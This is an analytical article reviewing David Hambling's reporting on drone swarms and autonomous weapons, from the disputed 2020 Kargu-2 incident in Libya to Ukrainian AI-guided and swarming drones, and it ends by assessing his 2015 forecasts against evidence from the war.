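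The second reason is hard to reconcile with Hambling's description of swarms as "unusually well-targeted" weapons of mass destruction. If a swarm can reliably pick out soldiers, Kallenborn's moral objection largely disappears, and only the number of deaths is left to justify the label. If it can't, it may still hit individuals precisely, but often the wrong ones. Hambling's phrase makes sense if it means that a swarm leaves the surrounding buildings standing, but that gives little indication of whether the dead would be combatants.

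Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would also have limited legal effect. If governments accepted Kallenborn's classification, swarms would fall under the treaties he names, which ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit. But no treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in general. Governments banned chemical and biological weapons through a separate convention for each, and they would have to negotiate another to ban swarms.

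Hambling said in the interview that "there are arguments" for classing very large swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for controlling them in a similar way. He was sympathetic to those arguments but did not fully endorse them. In the paper he warned governments that without "standards, principles or regulation" they would end up following the technology rather than directing it. He did not say which rules he wanted or call for a ban. Still, he saw a point in making rules even though he thought small armed drones had already spread, whereas in 2005 he had been pessimistic about banning thermobaric weapons. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been writing to suit the institute's readers, who are policymakers.

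The paper's best argument for acting early is Hambling's fear that a state with a new swarm might attack a neighbour before the neighbour acquired defences. A state that overestimated its swarm would still be tempted, so the argument doesn't depend on the swarm causing 10,000 deaths.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In early 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting the forces of General Khalifa Haftar over western Libya. Turkey had sent the government warships, air defences and military advisers despite a UN arms embargo. On 27 March the prime minister announced an offensive, and Haftar's forces were eventually driven out of the region.

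The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the embargo, reported the following March that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

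The word "or" in this passage leaves open which attacks involved the Kargu-2. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a data link. The experts did not identify a particular attack in which the weapons did this, or say that anyone died. The "significant casualties" in the report's next paragraph are Haftar's air defence systems.

Even the usual date, March 2020, is uncertain. The offensive began then, but the Panel recorded identifying the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May, though the drones may well have arrived earlier. The Panel had little reason to settle these questions, because its job was to establish whether Turkey had broken the embargo, and sending the drones broke it regardless of how they selected targets.

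The passage attracted little attention until New Scientist reported on it in late May 2021, according to *Deadly Drones Act Alone*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hambling wrote the story, headlined "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". Kallenborn wrote about the case for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* credits both with first reporting the incident.

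Others soon dropped the "may have". The headline of IFLScience's *An autonomous weaponized drone hunted down humans without command for first time* leaves it out, though the first sentence keeps it. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opens by stating flatly that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then adds "if confirmed".

By the end of June, George Mason University (2021) was promoting Kallenborn's views by referring to a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers". But Kallenborn, a fellow there, said in the university's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that "we don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people", only that it could be. The Futures Centre later wrote that the drone had autonomously attacked "a person", although the UN experts had not mentioned any individual victim.

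Some specialists objected quickly. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, noted that the UN experts had not made clear whether the Kargu-2 was flying autonomously or under manual control, according to WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations asked whether it had caused any casualties, and didn't see why the story was such big news when armies had used loitering munitions for some time. In June, James Vincent of The Verge asked, "Have autonomous robots started killing in war?" The International Committee of the Red Cross has since reprinted his article beside the UN paragraphs in its case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

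Franke had a good point about novelty. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya also listed an Israeli Harpy among the weapons that reached the government side. The Harpy dates from around 1990 and attacks radars by homing on their signals, without a person approving each target. The Libyan case would have been new if a drone had used image recognition to choose people or vehicles. New Scientist itself later credited the "first" to Ukraine, in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

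STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier claims that the drone could attack autonomously using artificial intelligence. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the story and a strong reason to play it down afterwards, so neither statement is strong evidence of what the drone could do.

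UNIDIR argued that governments shouldn't wait for an answer about the Kargu-2. The drone would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon if it could carry out a whole attack and distinguish between many kinds of target, but would be closer to a heat-seeking missile if it only locked on to a target and followed it. UNIDIR thought it probably fell somewhere in between, and expected many more weapons like it.

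A treaty that prohibits autonomy as such would be hard to enforce because violations would be hard to verify. An autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as one with a pilot, and even inspectors who took it apart might not learn what it can do. This is a more serious obstacle to a ban than the commercial availability of the parts.

UNIDIR went too far in treating the attack as proof that armies will use autonomous weapons before they are reliable, since it had just explained that nobody could tell whether this attack was autonomous. But the case does support Hambling's claim about proliferation whether or not the drone was flying autonomously, because a weapon sold as autonomous had reached a civil war despite an embargo. According to *Deadly Drones Act Alone*, the Turkish military had bought at least 500 Kargu-2s and STM was negotiating sales to three other countries.

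UNIDIR wanted governments to work out how to define, test and restrict such weapons before a UN conference on conventional weapons that December. The conference ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

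## Coverage of the war in Ukraine and present work, 2022 to 2026

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the weapons Hambling had written about for years came into daily use on both sides. He has covered the war mainly for Forbes, where he is a senior contributor. In National Security Journal, he wrote about the mockery the US Army received when it announced its "first live-grenade drop" on social media, years after Islamic State had begun dropping grenades from consumer drones.

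Other journalists now treat Hambling as a source. Ukrainian news sites summarise his articles within days, and Forces News, which covers the British armed forces, quoted him as a drone expert in May 2026. His sourcing matters more than it used to, because Ukrainian sites can repeat what a Ukrainian company told him and credit it to Forbes. Several other Forbes contributors also cover Ukrainian drones, so readers can't tell from the words "Forbes reports" who did the reporting.

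### Drones that choose their own targets

The Libyan case had left open whether a drone had ever attacked people without human approval. According to Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, Hambling reported in Forbes on 17 October 2023 that Ukrainian developers had confirmed such attacks on Russian forces. New Scientist carried the story the same month. The drone was the Saker Scout, a quadcopter from a company that had originally planned to sell artificial intelligence to small businesses. Its software could recognise 64 types of military object and navigate by landmarks when satellite signals failed. An operator could fly the drone by hand, send it to scout, or send it to find and attack targets by itself.

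The evidence for autonomous attacks came from the manufacturer, Saker, which said it was testing that mode on a "small scale". A Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had said in July that drones with artificial intelligence would help recognise and destroy Russian targets. His statement supports the claim about the software but doesn't establish that it attacked without human approval. The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone* noted that Saker designed the mode for vehicles, not people, and that New Scientist knew of no confirmed casualties.

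In Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?*, Tim Mahon thought the press had sensationalised the story but that it might hold a "kernel of truth". He pointed out that artillery shells also kill people nobody individually chose. The comparison is imperfect because a gunner decides where to aim the shell, whereas the Saker's software would decide whether an object was a tank. Mahon's better point was that such software often misidentifies things. A list of 64 recognisable objects doesn't show how often the drone would mistake a tractor for one of them.

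Others soon exaggerated the claim, as had happened with the Kargu-2. A Foreign Affairs extract that appears in Communications of the ACM's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* correctly attributed the claim to Saker but described a drone that decides "who to kill". *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), an academic position paper calling for limits on these weapons, cites Hambling's Forbes article.

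In June 2026 New Scientist published a stronger claim, that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) credits the story to Matthew Sparkes, not Hambling. Sparkes's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer and games entrepreneur who now makes drones, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

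He said that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched them to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked whatever they found. The drones had no video feed or other link to their operators. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

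If Kokhanovskyy is right, these were autonomous weapons by any ordinary definition. But nobody watched the attack, and people inferred the deaths from what the piloted drones found. The area saw heavy fighting in mid-2024, so another weapon could have killed the two soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, because he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

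Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Ukrainian military officials did not answer the magazine's questions. Gerald Mako, who studies military artificial intelligence, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that such claims will remain hard to check because a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. Without those records, it is easier to deny a violation of the laws of war or exaggerate a manufacturer's success.

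Ukraine apparently did not repeat the test. One academic concluded from this that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved is militarily better. That doesn't follow, because Ukraine's own rules would also explain why it stopped at one test.

### A carrier for small drones

Range was the most serious gap in the argument of *Swarm Troopers*. In April 2025 Hambling reported on a possible answer, Ukrainian carrier drones that take first-person-view (FPV) drones part of the way to their targets. An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through a live video link, usually with an explosive on board. Hambling found carriers with one, two, four or six FPVs, many still in development, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). The Russian state news agency TASS had reported attacks up to 40 kilometres behind Russian lines. TASS had little reason to advertise a Ukrainian success,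 so its report is useful evidence that carriers were in use.

On 26 May Hambling reported a much larger claim by Strategy Force Solutions, a Ukrainian startup, that its GOGOL-M had completed the first autonomous carrier missions in combat. The GOGOL-M is a fixed-wing drone with a six-metre wingspan. The company said it could fly 300 kilometres and release two attack drones to find and hit targets such as parked aircraft, air defences and oil depots.

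The operator sets a route before the flight. The company's software, called SmartPilot, then uses cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to locate the aircraft without satellite navigation. After release, software on the attack drones looks for the target and guides them into it. The carrier can also land near a target and wait for hours. One military operator told Hambling that he set the waypoints and watched the system work, which suggests that a person could see at least part of the mission, but not whether that person could stop an attack.

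Almost all the evidence came from the company. Its chief technology officer, identified only as Andrii, said the company could not yet share verifiable footage of an attack (Espreso, *Ukrainian military debuts AI-powered GOGOL-M drones against Russian targets*, 2025). The video it did release shows a catapult launch and a drone under each wing, as Army Technology described, so the aircraft exists. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, repeated the claims, but it had supported the project. A company representative gave the same 300-kilometre range to Janes, the defence publisher (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Strategy Force Solution develops ‘mother ship UAV' with 300 km range*, 2025).

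The company said it built 50 carriers and 400 attack drones a month, enough for four missions per carrier, which is consistent with its claim that the carriers are reusable. The stated flight time of ten hours is odd, because the company said the carrier returned only from missions of up to 100 kilometres each way. Even a 600-kilometre round trip in ten hours would require an average speed of just 60 kilometres an hour, so the flight time may be for an aircraft with a lighter load.

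The company's claim that a $10,000 mission could replace missiles costing $3 million to $5 million also needs qualification. The GOGOL-M carries at most nine kilograms, including both attack drones, so it could replace a missile only against fairly fragile targets. If the carrier doesn't return from a 300-kilometre mission, the buyer also has to replace a six-metre aircraft.

Euromaidan Press called the mission a "historic military breakthrough". Hambling was more restrained: "It may be Version 1.0, but it's already a problem for Russia." Even this assessment relies on the company's own account of the combat missions.

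### Footage and terminal guidance

Most drones with artificial intelligence in Ukraine use it only for terminal guidance, in which a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. Pilots often lose their video link on this stretch because the drone is flying low and close to enemy jammers. Terminal guidance means the drone can keep going after the link fails.

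The software learns to recognise vehicles and soldiers from large numbers of images. Hambling told Forces News (*Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*) that this training needs vast amounts of data and that Ukraine has a clear advantage over Russia. The item put Ukraine's drone footage in 2024 at 228 years of video and suggested the total might since have doubled. Litnarovych (2026) attributed the figure to Hambling in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* and said that Ukraine had collected the footage "during 2024 alone".

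That is a mistake. The figure originally comes from Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of OCHI, a non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. In December 2024 he told Reuters that OCHI had collected two million hours (228 years) of footage since 2022, a period of almost three years (RNZ, 2024).

Hambling's point holds despite the error. Ritters (2026) reported in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that in March 2026 Ukraine gave allied governments and defence companies access to more than two million hours of footage. But hours of video are a crude measure of useful data. Much drone footage shows empty fields, and footage from Ukraine may be less helpful to an army that expects to fight in a desert.

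Terminal guidance seems to raise hit rates considerably. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that it raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. DroneXL (2026) gave a direct-hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Forces News cited data suggesting that the software makes a novice pilot four times as effective, which is close to the increase Bondar reported.

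By Bondar's figures, an army needs five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two guided ones. If an ordinary drone costs $500, each hit costs at least $2,500. A guided drone with a 70% hit rate could therefore cost up to $1,750 without raising the cost per hit. This partly answers the objection that better software would eliminate the cost advantage of small drones.

But none of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, and crews may save the better drones for better pilots or more important targets. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew FPVs in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that 43% of his team's sorties hit their targets, well above Bondar's baseline. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions called off because of weather, faults or jamming. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, developers and soldiers told reporters that the new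 weapons were often less precise than a skilled pilot. The software probably helps most when the pilot is inexperienced or the jamming is heavy.

### From guidance to swarms

In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived. Both armies had run into trouble with machine learning on drones, and the Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition reportedly had glitches when it locked on to targets. Both armies were instead expanding their use of fibre-optic drones, which unspool a thin cable behind them so that jammers can't cut the link to the pilot. Bondar also found that Ukraine had achieved partial but not full autonomy.

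Fibre-optic drones fit poorly with Hambling's expectation that onboard software would be the answer to jamming. They avoid jamming by using a cable, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

Swarming nevertheless made progress. In September 2025 Alistair MacDonald of The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer for swarm attacks during much of the previous year. The drones determined among themselves which would attack first and when. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes this as the first known routine use of drone swarms in combat. Kallenborn said of drone swarms that "until now, they've been more prophecy than reality", according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

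These groups were small, usually about three drones. The crew had three people, compared with nine for a similar attack without the software, so there was still one person per drone. A RUSI researcher said the attacks fell short of what many would call a full swarm, with hundreds of drones moving together. Swarmer says a person must authorise every attack, so its drones are not autonomous weapons.

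By the end of 2025, some drones could pursue and hit a target unaided once someone had locked them on to it. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), weapons that could identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target with no human action had still not appeared. Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test is compatible with this, since a drone that attacks everything in an area doesn't have to rank its targets. His story, if true, shows that a crude form of full autonomy was possible earlier than most people thought, but not that the think tanks were wrong about what armies were routinely using.

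### The forecasts of Swarm Troopers

Hambling made four main predictions in 2015 that the war can help to check.

| Forecast | Evidence from the war | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Armies will use cheap drones in huge numbers | Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to make over 4.5 million in 2025 | Correct |
| Large, expensive systems will decline | Large drones have struggled, but jets, missiles and air defences remain in demand | Partly correct |
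| One operator will direct many drones | Software for dozens exists, but routine swarm attacks use only a few | Slower than he expected |
| Massed drones will overwhelm defences | Many get through, but defenders have adapted | Partly correct |

The first forecast has proved very accurate. At $500 each, 2.2 million drones would cost $1.1 billion, the price of about 37 to 55 Reapers. Ukraine had seven drone companies at the start of the full-scale war and about 500 by 2026, according to Forces News.

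Among expensive systems, Hambling was right about large drones, but partly for the wrong reason. Ukraine's Turkish Bayraktar TB2s were famous in the first weeks of the war, then became much less useful near the front once Russia organised its air defences. Ordinary missiles, rather than swarms of small drones, were mostly responsible for this. Ukraine kept asking for F-16s and Patriot air defence missiles, and Russian jets kept dropping heavy glide bombs that no small drone could replace.

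His prediction about operators was the most ambitious. A Ukrainian system called Pasika lets one person manage dozens of drones, according to Newser, but managing them in flight is easier than finding and attacking dozens of separate targets under fire.

The best evidence that small drones can get past defences is Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025. Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them close to the bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around half of those destroyed. The attack came close to fulfilling Hambling's prediction that small drones could neutralise an airbase, but it relied heavily on surprise, and each drone had its own pilot.

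Drone attacks have been less effective against defenders who expect them. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 810 long-range drones and decoys, and Ukraine said it stopped 747 of them. More than fifty still got through, so Hambling was right that numbers matter. But these drones are much too heavy for one person to carry, and an attack is hard to describe as overwhelming when defenders stop over 90% of the drones. Ukraine has also begun to use cheap drones as interceptors, which Hambling suggested in 2020.

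### Have drones transformed war?

Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of military tactics, argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that new technology had not revolutionised the war. He wrote that tank losses were heavy but comparable to those in the world wars, and that attacks succeeded or failed largely depending on how well troops used cover, dispersed and coordinated their weapons. His evidence came mostly from the first year and a half, before either side had as many FPVs as it did later. By early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. This is a major change in how armies fight, but the front still moves slowly, which is closer to what Biddle was trying to explain.

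Jajcay's criticism is harder for Hambling to dismiss because it concerns the cheap drones themselves. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he wrote that most of his team's successful strikes were on targets that another weapon had already hit. A mortar could have done many of the same jobs with shells costing less than $100 each, while an FPV cost about $500. He thought other armies should be careful about copying Ukraine.

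Hambling's "Version 1.0" comment on the GOGOL-M suggests he would answer that these weapons should be judged by how fast they are improving. Terminal guidance supports this view, since it addresses several of the failures Jajcay described. The comparison with mortars also leaves out range and precision. A mortar crew has to come within a few kilometres of its target and usually needs several shells to hit a vehicle, often with a drone overhead to correct its aim.

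But Ukraine also turned to FPVs because it was short of artillery shells, especially in the winter of 2023 to 2024. An army with plenty of shells would have less reason to use a $500 drone on a target within range of its guns.
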